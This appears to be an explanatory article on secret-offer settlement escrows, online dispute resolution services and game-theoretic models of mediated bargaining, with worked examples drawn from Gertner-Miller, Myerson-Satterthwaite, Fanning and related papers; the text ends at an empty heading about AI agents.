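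The less favourable result comes from Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements*. They used a laboratory experiment because online services keep their cases confidential and outsiders can get little data. In Lyon, they recruited 160 students to play buyers and sellers, standing in for defendants and plaintiffs. Each student played 40 rounds, with a new private limit each time and never with the same partner twice in a row. In every round, each side entered one sealed bid. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's, the sale went through at the seller's price.

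In half of the sessions, the software applied a tolerance of 30%, which Gabuthy and Marchand describe as the usual figure among online services. If the buyer's bid was below the seller's demand but would have reached it with 30% added, the sale went through at the midpoint of the two bids. The experiment also varied how likely the two limits were to overlap. In the table, the share of possible deals follows from the ranges of the limits, and the joint gain is the average amount a buyer and seller together earned per round, in the experiment's currency.

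| Buyer's limit; seller's limit | Deals possible | Settled, no tolerance | Settled, 30% tolerance | Joint gain, no tolerance | Joint gain, 30% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 100; 0 to 60 | 94% | 76.5% | 69.2% | 37.6 | 32.7 |
| 20 to 100; 0 to 80 | 72% | 54.3% | 57.8% | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Without the tolerance, 65.4% of pairs settled, compared with 63.5% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tolerance allowed more pairs of bids to settle, but it did not produce more deals because the buyers lowered their bids. Without it, they bid only 5% or 6% below their limits on average. With it, they bid 27% below when the limits were likely to overlap and 14% below when overlap was less likely. The sellers asked for far more than their limits under both rules. With the tolerance, only 39.1% of pairs made bids that would have met without it, and the remaining settlements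 depended on the extra 30%.

The machine sale shows why the buyers did this. Suppose the seller demands 90 and the buyer's limit is 100. Without the tolerance, the seller's demand sets the price, so a buyer who bids 100 pays 90. Bidding less can't lower the price, but it could lose the sale. With the tolerance, a bid of 70 still leads to a sale, because 70 plus 30% is 91. The buyer then pays 80, the midpoint between the bid and the demand. The buyer gains from bidding low unless the bid is so low that the sale fails.

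When limits were less likely to overlap, the tolerance produced slightly more settlements. Gabuthy and Marchand think a serious risk of deadlock made the buyers less aggressive. But the joint gain stayed at 22.1, with sellers earning about 2.5 more per round and buyers about 2.5 less. When limits were more likely to overlap, the tolerance reduced the joint gain by 13%.

The two experiments are compatible because they compare different things. Babcock and Landeo compared bargaining with and without an escrow. Gabuthy and Marchand kept the bids secret in every session, so their results can't show whether secrecy helps. Their students also had little reason to want secrecy. The limits were private values, bargaining ended after a single bid, and each new round brought a new partner and a new limit, so nobody could use a refused concession against the person who had made it. An escrow protects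 bidders more in a lawsuit, where values are common and talks continue after a refusal. The evidence favours a secret escrow over open bargaining alone when the parties have different information, and it counts against adding a tolerance. Cybersettle had both secret bids and a tolerance, so neither experiment shows whether the service as a whole increased settlements.

### What the parties have to trust

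In all these arrangements, the parties must trust the intermediary to keep silent, compare the bids correctly, treat both sides alike and use the information for nothing else.

Confidentiality covers an offer's existence as well as its size, but the online services are less strict about hiding its existence than Gertner and Miller's clerk. Cybersettle tells the claimant in its letter of invitation that the insurer has put the case into the system, and Smartsettle ONE notifies a party when the other has made a secret bid. Such signals disclose little if the insurer uses the service for every claim. Human mediators have more to keep secret, because the parties also tell them their reasons and doubts. A mediator who remarks that the other side is "very close" can undo the protection of a secret yes. Software doesn't make such remarks, but people run it, and Burchetta and Brofman's design lets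 authorised administrators review and modify cases.

Mistakes in the comparison are hard to detect. Suppose the buyer bids 100 and the seller 80, but a clerk misreads the 100 as 10 and reports no deal. Each side will conclude that the other was unwilling, and neither can discover the error. Cybersettle deletes failed bids, which prevents anyone from disclosing them later but also destroys the evidence that would expose an error. An intermediary that keeps the bids for an audit can correct its mistakes, but the stored bids could leak.

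An intermediary could also secretly favour one side. If the clerk told the buyer that the seller had entered 80, the buyer could bid 80 and pay 10 less than the midpoint price, and the seller would see an ordinary settlement. Commercial services have some reason to please insurers, who may bring them thousands of cases, while most claimants appear once. In Cybersettle's procedure the insurer enters the case and can set the tolerance, although the claimant's lawyer must accept it. Thiessen and Holt call their server unbiased, yet they also tell insurers that it gives them a chance to settle claims for less than in the past. The formula treats both sides alike, so this does not prove bias, but a claimant would have reason to ask who pays for the service.

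The information is also valuable after the case is over. Burchetta and Brofman delete the bids but keep the settlement amounts in a database, which users can search by court, place or paying organisation to estimate what future cases are worth. An insurer that wants to look tough to the next claimant may not want this public record of what it agreed to pay. Smartsettle ONE can't delete each failed bid immediately, because its formula needs the previous secret bid to measure the last move. Over many cases, such bids would show how far an insurer usually moves and when it stops. The same records could be used against claimants. Thiessen and Holt note that an insurer can automate all of its moves, and that the company behind Smartsettle is working on a server with knowledge of similar past cases. If one company stores the claimants' secret bids and also supplies the program that bids for the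 insurer, the claimants have to trust it not to let the program use their bids.

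## How keeping refused offers secret changes bargaining

Keeping refused offers secret helps only if it changes what the parties are willing to offer. Economists have used game theory to work out when this should happen. Gertner and Miller modelled a court that adds one secret round to ordinary settlement talks, and Jarque and colleagues modelled a mediator who receives every offer over a long period. In both models, a party hesitates to concede because of what the other side will conclude from a concession.

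### The adverse inference

The defendant takes an early, reasonable demand as a sign that the plaintiff's case is weak, so he refuses it and makes a lower counteroffer. If she stays silent, he may infer that her case is strong and offer more. Both responses discourage a plaintiff with a weak case from making a reasonable demand, even though she has the most to gain from settling.

If evidence were easy to show, the plaintiff with the largest damages would produce hers, then the plaintiff with the next largest, and so on until silence was proof of a weak case. Gertner and Miller give reasons why this doesn't happen. The defendant may not be sure that the plaintiff knows how large her damages are, so her silence could mean ignorance. A litigant with bad evidence may also wait in the hope that the other side never finds it. After discovery, both sides know roughly the same things, which fits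 the observation that many cases settle between discovery and trial. On this view, an escrow could let those cases settle before the parties pay for discovery.

### A lawsuit without an escrow

Suppose a plaintiff's damages are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. She knows the figure, the defendant doesn't, and both know he will lose at trial. She can open with a demand. If he refuses it, each side spends 50 on the case, and then he makes a final offer. If she refuses that, each side spends another 100 on a trial, which awards her exactly her damages.

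If the defendant raises his final offer by 1, another 0.1% of plaintiffs accept. He saves 200 on each of them, because he avoids his own trial costs of 100 and pays 100 less than the plaintiff's damages. This saves him an average of 0.20 across all plaintiffs. But he also pays 1 more to every plaintiff who would have accepted anyway, so the gain and the loss balance when 20% of plaintiffs accept. He therefore offers 100, and plaintiffs with damages up to 200 accept, because at trial they would net 100 less than their damages. The other 80% go to trial, so each side expects to spend 50 plus 80% of 100, or 130.

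Both sides would save money if the weaker plaintiffs settled at the start. Suppose that plaintiffs with damages up to 200 tried to do so with an open demand. A plaintiff with damages of exactly 200 could instead stay silent. The defendant would conclude that her damages were above 200 and make a final offer of 300, which is worth 250 to her after her costs of 50, so she won't demand less than 250. But a defendant who hears a demand of 250 knows that her damages are at most 200. He can refuse, spend 50, and then offer 100, which she will accept. This costs him 150 instead of 250, so he refuses the demand.

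Other demands fail too. If plaintiffs with damages up to 400 made the early demand, they would want at least 450, but refusing would cost the defendant only 300 on average. If every plaintiff made the same demand, the defendant would learn nothing from it and would expect to pay only 630 by refusing, but a plaintiff with damages of 1,000 can net 850 at trial and won't ask for less. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own, and this game therefore has none with early settlement.

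Secrecy isn't always necessary for settlement. If the damages could be anything from 0 to 500, the strongest plaintiff would accept 350, while refusing would cost the defendant 360, so every case would settle at once. With these costs, open bargaining fails once the range of possible damages is wider than about 524.

### Why refusing no longer pays

Now the court adds an escrow before the first open demand. In the equilibrium that saves the most money, the defendant and every plaintiff with damages up to 200 submit 250, so those cases settle immediately. If no settlement is announced, the defendant concludes that the damages are above 200 and later makes a final offer of 300. Plaintiffs with damages up to 400 accept it.

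The plaintiffs are asking for the same 250 that the defendant refused in open bargaining, but now he has to decide before he learns anything. If he submits no offer, he hears only that there is no settlement, no matter what the plaintiff asked for. He can't pick out the weak plaintiffs and offer them 100, because he still faces the full range from 0 to 1,000. The table gives his average cost, including his own legal costs, for each group of plaintiffs.

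| Plaintiff's damages | Share of cases | Defendant submits 250, then offers 300 | Defendant submits nothing, then offers 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | 20% | 250 | 150 |
| 200 to 400 | 20% | 350 | 450 |
| 400 to 1,000 | 60% | 850 | 850 |
| All cases | 100% | 630 | 630 |

The defendant saves 100 on each of the weakest plaintiffs by staying out. But his final offer of 100 is now too low for plaintiffs with damages between 200 and 400, who go to trial and cost him 100 more each. The two effects cancel, so he gains nothing by staying out.

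Each side's expected legal costs fall from 130 to 100. The plaintiffs receive the whole benefit. Their average return after costs rises from 370 to 430, while the defendant still pays 630. The defendant would do better in an equilibrium where only plaintiffs with damages up to 100 settle through the escrow, at a price of 150. That would cost him 625 and leave the plaintiffs with 395. He wouldn't accept a cut-off above 200. At 300, for example, the escrow price would be 350 and his average cost 645, so he would submit nothing.

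The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody uses the escrow, because neither the plaintiff nor the defendant gains by submitting a figure if the other submits nothing. In the example, even the plaintiffs who use the escrow are indifferent to it. Anyone with damages up to 400 nets 250 either by taking that amount at once or by waiting, paying 50 and accepting 300. The predicted savings depend on the weaker half of this group choosing the escrow.

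Settling more cases doesn't make the settlements more accurate here. A plaintiff who has suffered no damage nets 250 with the escrow, compared with 50 without it. The average gap between a plaintiff's damages and what she receives after costs is 132.5 with or without the escrow, although it falls to 127.5 in the equilibrium that is best for the defendant. The higher payments to the weakest plaintiffs are also a reason to take the risk of speculative lawsuits seriously, although Gertner and Miller doubted that the risk would be large.

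The size of the benefit depends on when the parties spend their money. In the example, most costs come at trial. If the earlier stage costs as much as trial or more, some cases settle through open offers, and an escrow typically helps less. Gertner and Miller found no case in their model where adding an escrow raised costs.

### What a failure still costs a reasonable bidder

The escrow weakens the adverse inference but doesn't remove it, because a failed bid still raises the defendant's estimate of the damages. In this lawsuit, he raises his final offer from 100 to 300 after his 250 bid fails, so a weak plaintiff won't settle through the escrow for less than 250. A defendant who submits no serious offer doesn't make this inference.

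That exception matters more when the defendant also has a secret, such as how likely a court is to find him liable. In open bargaining, a weak plaintiff might aim her demand at defendants who expect to lose. But a defendant who expects to win also hears the demand and can use it to make a low counteroffer, and one who expects to lose can refuse it to pass for one who expects to win. With an escrow, the confident defendant submits nothing and learns nothing about her. In Gertner and Miller's numerical example with secrets on both sides, open bargaining produced no early settlement, while an escrow let weak plaintiffs settle with the defendants most likely to be found liable.

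The result also depends on the parties having only one chance to bid. Suppose the court held a second escrow immediately after the first, before either side had spent anything. If the first escrow had settled every case with damages up to 200, the defendant would learn from its failure that the damages were higher, and he might then be willing to submit as much as 450. A plaintiff with damages of 100 would therefore skip the first escrow to get the higher settlement in the second. The defendant would expect this and have no reason to bid in the first either. A chance to revise bids thus restores the incentive to wait that made open bargaining fail.

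When new evidence justifies more rounds, Gertner and Miller suggest holding them shortly after a case begins, just before discovery and just before trial, so that each round comes before a large expense. They couldn't determine the best number of rounds from theory, since it depends on the costs and on how much the parties learn at each stage.

### Anchors and discounted concessions

The model also leaves out anchoring, the tendency of later offers to stay close to the first one even when it had little justification. A litigant who would accept a moderate sum may avoid naming it for fear of anchoring the rest of the talks. A failed escrow bid can't have this effect because the opponent never sees the figure.

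In a lawsuit, it is rational to discount an adversary's concessions somewhat, because a lower demand is evidence that the claim is worth less. Reactive devaluation is discounting them beyond what that evidence justifies, so a party that concedes can't count on getting anything in return. In an escrow, each side learns of the other's concession only once the case has settled, when discounting it can no longer affect the outcome.

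Secrecy is a disadvantage for negotiators who want to anchor the talks, because a hidden figure can't influence anyone. Some practitioners recommend making the first offer in order to anchor. Gertner and Miller expected litigants to make aggressive offers openly and realistic ones in the escrow, so an escrow may leave the public offers as far apart as before. In Babcock and Landeo's experiment, an escrow raised settlement rates, but the experiment didn't separate psychological effects such as anchoring from the adverse inference.

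### A mediator who filters offers over time

In an escrow with one round, the parties can't respond to delay. Jarque and colleagues studied "filtered communication", in which the parties can bargain for as long as they like but send all their offers to a mediator. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit and can agree only on prices from a fixed list. A deal is worth less to both the longer it takes. Each side tells the mediator what price it would accept, and can improve that offer at any time but can't withdraw it. Otherwise, either side could briefly offer a compromise to see whether the other had already moved, then take it back. The mediator says nothing until the two offers are compatible, then announces the deal.

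Suppose the listed prices are 25, 50 and 75. The seller's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 75, and the buyer's anything from 25 to 100. The seller starts by asking for 75 and the buyer by offering 25.

In one equilibrium, neither side uses the middle price. Each waits for the other to give in completely, which game theorists call a war of attrition. A seller with a low limit gives in sooner, because it would gain more from a sale and so loses more by waiting. A seller with a limit of 0 accepts 25 immediately. With a limit of 10, it holds out until delay has destroyed 31% of the value of a deal, and with a limit of 20, until delay has destroyed 73%. A seller whose limit is above 25 never gives in. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60, they never trade, although 50 would suit both.

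A mediator can't rule out this equilibrium. If the buyer will only ever offer 25 or 75, a seller who lowers its price to 50 doesn't get a deal any sooner, and gets 50 instead of 75 if the buyer later gives in.

In another equilibrium, the parties do use the middle price. A seller moves from 75 to 50 after some time and later, if its limit allows, to 25. The buyer can't tell which of these moves the seller has made, so the seller can wait at 50 without giving the buyer a reason to hold out for 25. Two parties eventually agree if at least one of the three prices is within both their limits. Some parties with overlapping limits still make no deal. For example, if the seller's limit is 52 and the buyer's is 70, none of the three prices lies between them.

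Jarque and colleagues calculated how the number of prices affects the parties' expected joint gain, minus the value lost to delay. They fixed the lowest price at 25 and the highest at 75, and added evenly spaced prices between them. The table shows their figures converted to this scale and, for comparison, the gain if every pair with an overlap agreed immediately.

| Prices the parties use | Limits: seller 12.5 to 75, buyer 25 to 87.5 | Limits: seller 18.75 to 75, buyer 25 to 81.25 |
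|---|---|---|
| 2 (war of attrition) | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| 9 | No such equilibrium | 3.4 |
| Immediate agreement on every overlap | 17.8 | 12.8 |

One compromise price helps a great deal. Further prices make more deals possible but also slow the parties down, by adding places to pause before the prices that were already available. As the steps become smaller, each new price makes fewer additional deals possible but still causes delay. Among the equilibria that use compromises, expected welfare therefore falls as the number of compromises rises. In the examples, the equilibrium with the most prices does no better than the war of attrition at the point where that equilibrium first becomes possible.

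A mediator could act on this by announcing a short list of prices and refusing to consider others. The calculations assume that both sides are equally patient and that limits are spread evenly. Jarque and colleagues note that the best number of prices could be higher or lower than three with other distributions. The compromise equilibria also exist only if few parties could give in completely. If many could, each side would do better to wait for the other to give in than to compromise.

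The comparison also depends on what would happen without the mediator. Ponsatí found earlier that, with three possible prices, open bargaining leads to the war of attrition if the parties respond only to current offers and beliefs. More elaborate strategies can also produce compromises, though with periods in which nobody moves. Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, argues that the calculations therefore can't show that mediation is beneficial, because they compare it only with the war of attrition. Real negotiators seem to do better than that. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, field studies of union contracts found more compromise settlements than war-of-attrition models predict, and one side rarely conceded completely.

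### Bidding without knowing the odds

The parties in these models know how likely each possible limit is. Real negotiators rarely do, and a strategy based on mistaken odds can go wrong. In *Robust bilateral trade and mediated bargaining*, Čopič and Ponsatí (2008) looked for strategies that don't depend on the odds. A mediator again keeps the bids secret until they are compatible. In what they call a regular robust equilibrium, each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's whatever the other's limit is, and every pair whose limits overlap eventually agrees. If both parties are risk-neutral and equally impatient, exactly one such equilibrium splits the gain equally.

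Suppose the seller of the used machine has a limit of 80 and the buyer a limit of 100, and everyone knows that the gain from a sale can't be more than 40. Each side starts with a margin of 20 from its limit, half of that maximum, so the seller secretly asks for 100 and the buyer secretly offers 80. Both margins then shrink in proportion to the value that remains in a deal. When delay has halved that value, the margins are 10, both sides are at 90, and the mediator announces the sale. Each side gains 10, which is worth only 5 because of the delay.

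The seller can't improve on this by conceding faster or more slowly. If it gave in earlier, when 60% of the value remained, the price would be 88 and its gain of 8 would be worth 4.8. If it held out until only 40% remained, the price would be 92 and its gain of 12 would also be worth 4.8. The same calculation works for any buyer's limit that leaves an overlap, so the seller needn't guess it.

This result depends on secrecy. If the seller saw the buyer's opening bid of 80, it could add 20 and learn that the buyer's limit was 100. It would then have a reason to hold out, and the buyer would have a reason to start lower.

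Delay keeps the parties honest, because a side that pretends to have a tougher limit has to wait longer. When the overlap between their limits is small, waiting loses much of the gain. A pair with the largest possible gain, 40, trades at once, while a pair with a gain of 10 waits until three-quarters of the value is gone.

The parties could get the same expected result without waiting. If the seller's limit can't be below 70 and the buyer's can't be above 110, the mediator can draw a price at random from 70 to 110 and ask each side for a yes or no. The price falls between their limits of 80 and 100 half the time, and each side then gains 10 on average, so each again expects 5. In *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (2015), Čopič and Ponsatí prove more generally that the best trading procedures that don't depend on how likely different limits are give risk-neutral parties the same payoffs as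 a suitable random choice of price. Bargaining over time through a mediator therefore still loses some of the gains from trade, but through delay rather than the failed sales that a random price causes.

### What the mediator's silence reveals

Economists disagree about whether a mediator with no information of its own can help the parties. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, modelled a go-between in a conflict and found that the disputants could reach every outcome of mediation by talking directly, because their incentive to lie to the mediator cancelled any advantage. In this model, though, the parties exchange messages before acting rather than making concessions over time.

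Fanning studied a longer negotiation in which secrecy can undermine its own purpose. Two parties are dividing 100, and each demands 75. Each has a 25% chance of being inflexible, meaning it will never accept less. A flexible party would rather settle, but if it reveals this, the other side will wait for it to give in. Without a mediator, flexible parties therefore imitate inflexible ones, and the resulting delay leaves each flexible party with an expected payoff of 25, the same as conceding at the start.

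Suppose a mediator proposes an even split and announces it only if both sides privately accept. If every flexible party accepted, a party that accepted and heard no announcement would know the other was inflexible. It would then give up at once and take 25. But a flexible party that expected this would reject the split, wait for the other side to give up, and collect 75 instead of 50. So flexible parties won't always accept. Fanning proves that the outcome is no better than without a mediator, even if flexible parties accept only some of the time.

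The mediator can solve this by sometimes staying silent even when both parties have accepted. In the example, it can announce the deal in 79% of such cases. A party that said yes and hears nothing then sees only a 62% chance that the other side is inflexible, so it doesn't give up immediately, and a party that said no gains less by refusing. Flexible parties are now willing to accept, and each expects about 40 instead of 25. If everyone knew from the start which parties were flexible, a flexible party would expect 44.

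Jarque and colleagues' mediator does not need these deliberate failures because it can match parties who would never have agreed otherwise, such as the seller with a limit of 40 and the buyer with a limit of 60. Those extra deals give the parties a reason to compromise. In Fanning's model, two flexible parties would eventually agree without the mediator, so it can only save them time.

A mediator who withholds a deal on purpose must resist announcing it, since both sides would prefer an agreement at that point. *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (Fanning, 2023) works out the best strategy for a mediator in this kind of negotiation. The mediator asks for private information immediately but waits before suggesting any agreement, and settles cases between two flexible parties sooner than those involving an inflexible one. Even this strategy helps only if the chance that each side is inflexible is lower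 than the share it demands. For example, if each side demands 75 out of 100, a mediator can't improve on unmediated bargaining once each is at least 75% likely to be inflexible.

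## Whether the parties state their true limits

Keeping refused offers secret removes the penalty for making them, but each party still has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Under the midpoint rule, a buyer whose limit is 100 pays less by entering 90 than by entering 100, as long as the sale still goes through. Each side therefore has to weigh a better price against the risk of losing a deal that both would have accepted.

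### How far the parties shade their bids

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this trade-off in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, their 1983 paper on sealed offers. In the standard example, their auction works like a settlement escrow with a midpoint price and a single attempt, and each limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best-known equilibrium is:

- buyer's bid = 2/3 × buyer's limit + 1/12
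- seller's demand = 2/3 × seller's limit + 1/4

The bid reaches the demand only if two-thirds of the difference between the limits is at least 1/4 − 1/12, or 1/6, so the buyer's limit must exceed the seller's by at least 1/4.

If the limits in the machine sale can be anything from 0 to 200, the two constants become 16.67 and 50, and a deal requires the buyer's limit to be at least 50 above the seller's. A seller with a limit of 80 demands 103.33 and a buyer with a limit of 100 bids 83.33, so the escrow reports no deal, although any price from 80 to 100 would suit both.

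Neither side gains by stating a limit closer to its true one. The sellers' demands are spread evenly from 50 to 183.33, so a buyer who raises its bid by 1 can buy from another 0.75% of sellers. It gains 16.67 from each of those purchases, for an average gain of 0.125. But in the 25% of cases where it would have bought anyway, the higher bid raises the price by 0.50, which costs it 0.125 on average and cancels the gain.

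The buyer's limit is higher than the seller's in half of all cases, but it is higher by 1/4 or more in only 9/32 of all cases (28%). The average gain from those sales is 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/64. If every overlap led to a sale, the expected gain would be 1/6. The auction captures 84% of that because the deals it loses would have produced only small gains. The table compares it with other rules for the same limits.

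| Rule | Pairs that trade | Share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Every overlap leads to a sale | 50% | 100% |
| Midpoint, with both sides shading | 28% | 84% |
| The seller's demand sets the price | 25% | 75% |
| Fixed price of 100 on the 0 to 200 scale | 25% | 75% |

Under the third rule, which Gabuthy and Marchand used in their sessions without a tolerance, the buyer has no reason to understate their limit. The seller compensates by overstating theirs more, so a seller with a limit of 80 demands 140. A fixed price makes both sides honest, but only because it does not depend on how much either would gain.

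An opponent who knows the equilibrium can work out a party's limit from its shaded bid, because each limit leads to a different one. Suppose a seller with a limit of 60 demands 90, and a buyer with a limit of 120 bids 96.67. They trade at the midpoint, 93.33, so the buyer can work out the demand of 90 and then the limit of 60.

The midpoint auction also has other equilibria. Both sides may treat 100 as the only serious figure, which makes it a fixed price. Or, as in Gertner and Miller's model, neither side enters a serious figure and they don't trade.

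### Why no procedure removes the problem

In the same year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure could eliminate the loss. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over one item, and each simply wants the largest expected gain in money.
- Each knows its own limit but not the other's. The two limits are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range.
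- The ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be possible.
- Each side takes part only if, knowing its own limit, it doesn't expect to lose by doing so.
- No outsider adds money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's.

Honesty would be the best policy if an intermediary charged the buyer the seller's limit and paid the seller the buyer's limit. In the machine sale, the buyer would pay 80 and the seller would receive 100. Each party's own figure would determine only whether a sale takes place, so neither could improve its price by lying. Both would tell the truth, and every overlap would lead to a sale. But the intermediary would have to supply the missing 20. With limits spread from 0 to 200, it would pay out 33.33 per negotiation on average, which is the whole expected gain from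 trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof shows that any other procedure that keeps both parties honest and produces the same sales needs at least as large a subsidy. Without that subsidy, some sales have to fail so that a party that exaggerates its limit risks losing something.

The theorem covers long negotiations as well as single bids. If some procedure had an efficient equilibrium, an intermediary could ask each party for its limit and then carry out the strategy that a party with that limit would have used. Lying to the intermediary would be equivalent to using the strategy for a different limit in the original procedure, which by assumption can't benefit the liar. Using the intermediary would therefore be an efficient procedure in which both parties state their true limits, and the theorem rules that out.

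The theorem also applies to cryptographic protocols, for the same reason. A protocol that replaces the intermediary can hide the two bids, compare them correctly and prevent either side from changing its bid afterwards. But it applies the same rule to the same inputs as the intermediary would, so a buyer gains as much from entering 83.33 instead of 100 as it would with a court clerk.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that when both limits are spread evenly over the same range, no procedure produces a larger expected gain than the auction with the bids given above. The auction still misses 16% of the possible gains. The result does not apply to the auction's other equilibria, or to every distribution of limits.

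The assumptions leave exceptions. If everyone knows that the seller would take less than 90 and the buyer would pay more than 90, a fixed price of 90 always works. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reports that markets approach efficiency as buyers and sellers become numerous, and that an uninformed third party willing to absorb a loss can sometimes make efficient trade possible. According to the paper, no earlier success was known with one buyer and one seller alone. The textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* reports that the shape of the distributions doesn't matter. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showed in 1992 that correlation between the parties' information does. If the seller's limit is evidence about the buyer's, an intermediary can check each report against the other.

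Allowing the parties to propose procedures as well as prices doesn't remove the loss either. *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2024), a preliminary draft, studies parties who can offer each other any procedure, such as a menu of prices or a form of arbitration. The outcome is as efficient as any rules could make it, given that neither party can prove what the item is worth to it, but the item still sometimes ends up with the party that values it less.

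The auction's 84% also depends on the parties stopping after one attempt. A buyer with a limit of 100 who hears "no deal" can infer that the seller's limit is above 50, which still leaves a one-in-three chance of an overlap. Unless both parties have committed to walking away, they have reason to keep talking, as litigants do after Gertner and Miller's escrow fails. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, which studies such open-ended talks, finds that the parties who expect the largest gains settle first. It also finds that the talks are still inefficient, and more so when the parties are less certain of each other's preferences.

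### When a mediator can help without information or power

A mediator can sometimes improve on direct talks even if it knows only what the parties tell it and can't pay or force them to agree. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) traces this idea to a 1991 book by Myerson. His mediator can persuade the parties to be honest by keeping their statements confidential, and then recommend terms that leave each unsure how strong the other is.

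Casella and colleagues used a version of the model in *Mediation and Peace*, which Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani published in 2015. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of being strong or weak. A war destroys 30 of that value. If the countries are equally strong, each gets 35, and otherwise the strong one gets all 70. A strong country that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects 52.5 from a war, so it rejects an equal split.

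The mediator asks each country in private whether it is strong, and announces in advance how it will respond:

| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends 70–30 in 5/8 of cases and 50–50 in 3/8 |
| Both strong | Recommends 50–50 in half of cases and otherwise abandons the talks, which means war |

A strong country that hears "50–50" can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The chance that its opponent is weak is 3/7, which makes a war worth exactly 50, so it may as well accept. A weak country gains nothing by claiming to be strong, because the risk that the mediator will abandon the talks offsets the better terms it might get. If both countries are honest and accept, they avoid war in 87.5% of cases.

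If they honestly told each other their strength instead, a strong country that knew its opponent was weak would always need 70 and never accept 50. Weak countries would then have more reason to bluff, and strong pairs would have to fight more often to deter them. At best, they would reach peace in 80% of cases. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani proved that mediation beats every form of direct talks in their model when strong countries are neither too rare nor too common, which in this example means that a country has a 40% to 57% chance of being strong. The mediator must be able to commit to abandoning some talks, like the mediator in Fanning's model that sometimes withholds a deal.

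A go-between couldn't improve on direct talks in Fey and Ramsay's model, and Casella and colleagues attribute this to the kind of secret involved, which is each side's own cost of fighting. An opponent's strength affects what a country would win in a war, but the opponent's cost doesn't, so uncertainty about that cost can't make an offer more attractive. The seller's limit in the machine sale is the same kind of secret as the cost of fighting, so a mediator would have to help in some other way, such as by changing how the parties concede over time.

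The laboratory results were less encouraging than the theory. Casella and colleagues had some subjects send messages about their strength directly to each other and others send them to a computer that applied the best mediation rule. Subjects were significantly more honest with the computer, and more willing to admit weakness, but they reached peaceful agreements no more often. One explanation is that the most peaceful equilibrium is fragile. In the example above, a strong country that hears "50–50" is indifferent between peace and war. If even a few weak countries claim to be strong, its opponent is a little more likely to be weak, and war becomes the better choice. The subjects' mistakes reduced their own payoffs only slightly but led to considerably more conflict.

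Many intermediaries also take sides. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary*, models an agent that, like an estate agent, earns a percentage of the sale price and so wants a high one. The agent can only suggest a price, which either side may refuse. When the commission is small enough, the best attainable outcome can still be better than when the seller makes the offer. The agent doesn't know the seller's limit, so it may propose a price below that limit, and the sale then fails. But this gives a seller with a low limit less reason to claim a high one, because the agent may propose the low price anyway. A seller that makes its own offers would never knowingly propose a price below its limit.

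In Yamaguchi's model, an unbiased intermediary always does better than a biased one. Yamaguchi contrasts this with Andrew Kydd's 2003 work on international disputes, in which only a biased intermediary can reduce the chance of conflict. In that line of research, mediators often have their own information, and the difficulty is getting the parties to believe them. An intermediary may also break its own rules for profit. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Akbarpour and Li that many standard procedures become infeasible if a rational auctioneer can exploit what it learns and nothing else binds it.

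### Proving a limit instead of stating it

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that a party can state its limit but can't prove it. If the seller could prove that the machine earns 80 in its workshop, and the buyer could prove that it would earn 100 in its own, neither could misstate its limit. Parties with good evidence often have reason to show it without being asked, unless it would also reveal something harmful to them.

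*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example from international conflict. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a territory, and a refusal means war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and country 2 wins 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. Country 2 therefore expects 60 from a war if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. If country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 20. A strong country 2 refuses, and they fight. Country 1 expects 20 from the war and country 2 expects 60, although a 30–70 split would have given each 10 more.

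Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of its two sites is vulnerable to a sneak attack. Country 1 wouldn't risk a sneak attack without knowing the site. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though Country 2 could have proved its strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional. Before anyone acts, each side submits a device, a binding rule that sets what it will disclose and do, depending on the other side's device. Under its device, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to the agreed split and to not launching a sneak attack. Otherwise country 2 discloses nothing and takes whatever action leaves country 1 worst off.

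DiGiovanni and Clifton study commitment devices that can disclose a party's private information and punish a counterpart that refuses to disclose its own. They prove that these devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each party, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure against that punishment. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for commitments without disclosure, but hers also required that the outcome give no party a reason to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that condition because a party can't disclose false information. It can only refuse to disclose, which triggers the punishment. Efficient outcomes that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out therefore become possible.

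In the machine sale, each side could submit a device that opens that side's books and trades at the midpoint of the two proven limits, only if the other side's device does the same. The price would be 90, and the parties would trade whenever their limits overlapped. But the devices would open the books even when no deal was possible. If the seller's limit were 100 and the buyer's 80, the parties would learn each other's limits and leave without a sale. An agreement-only protocol would have kept both limits secret. Combining the two approaches would require a way to feed proven limits into the secret comparison.

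### What the devices would require of AI agents

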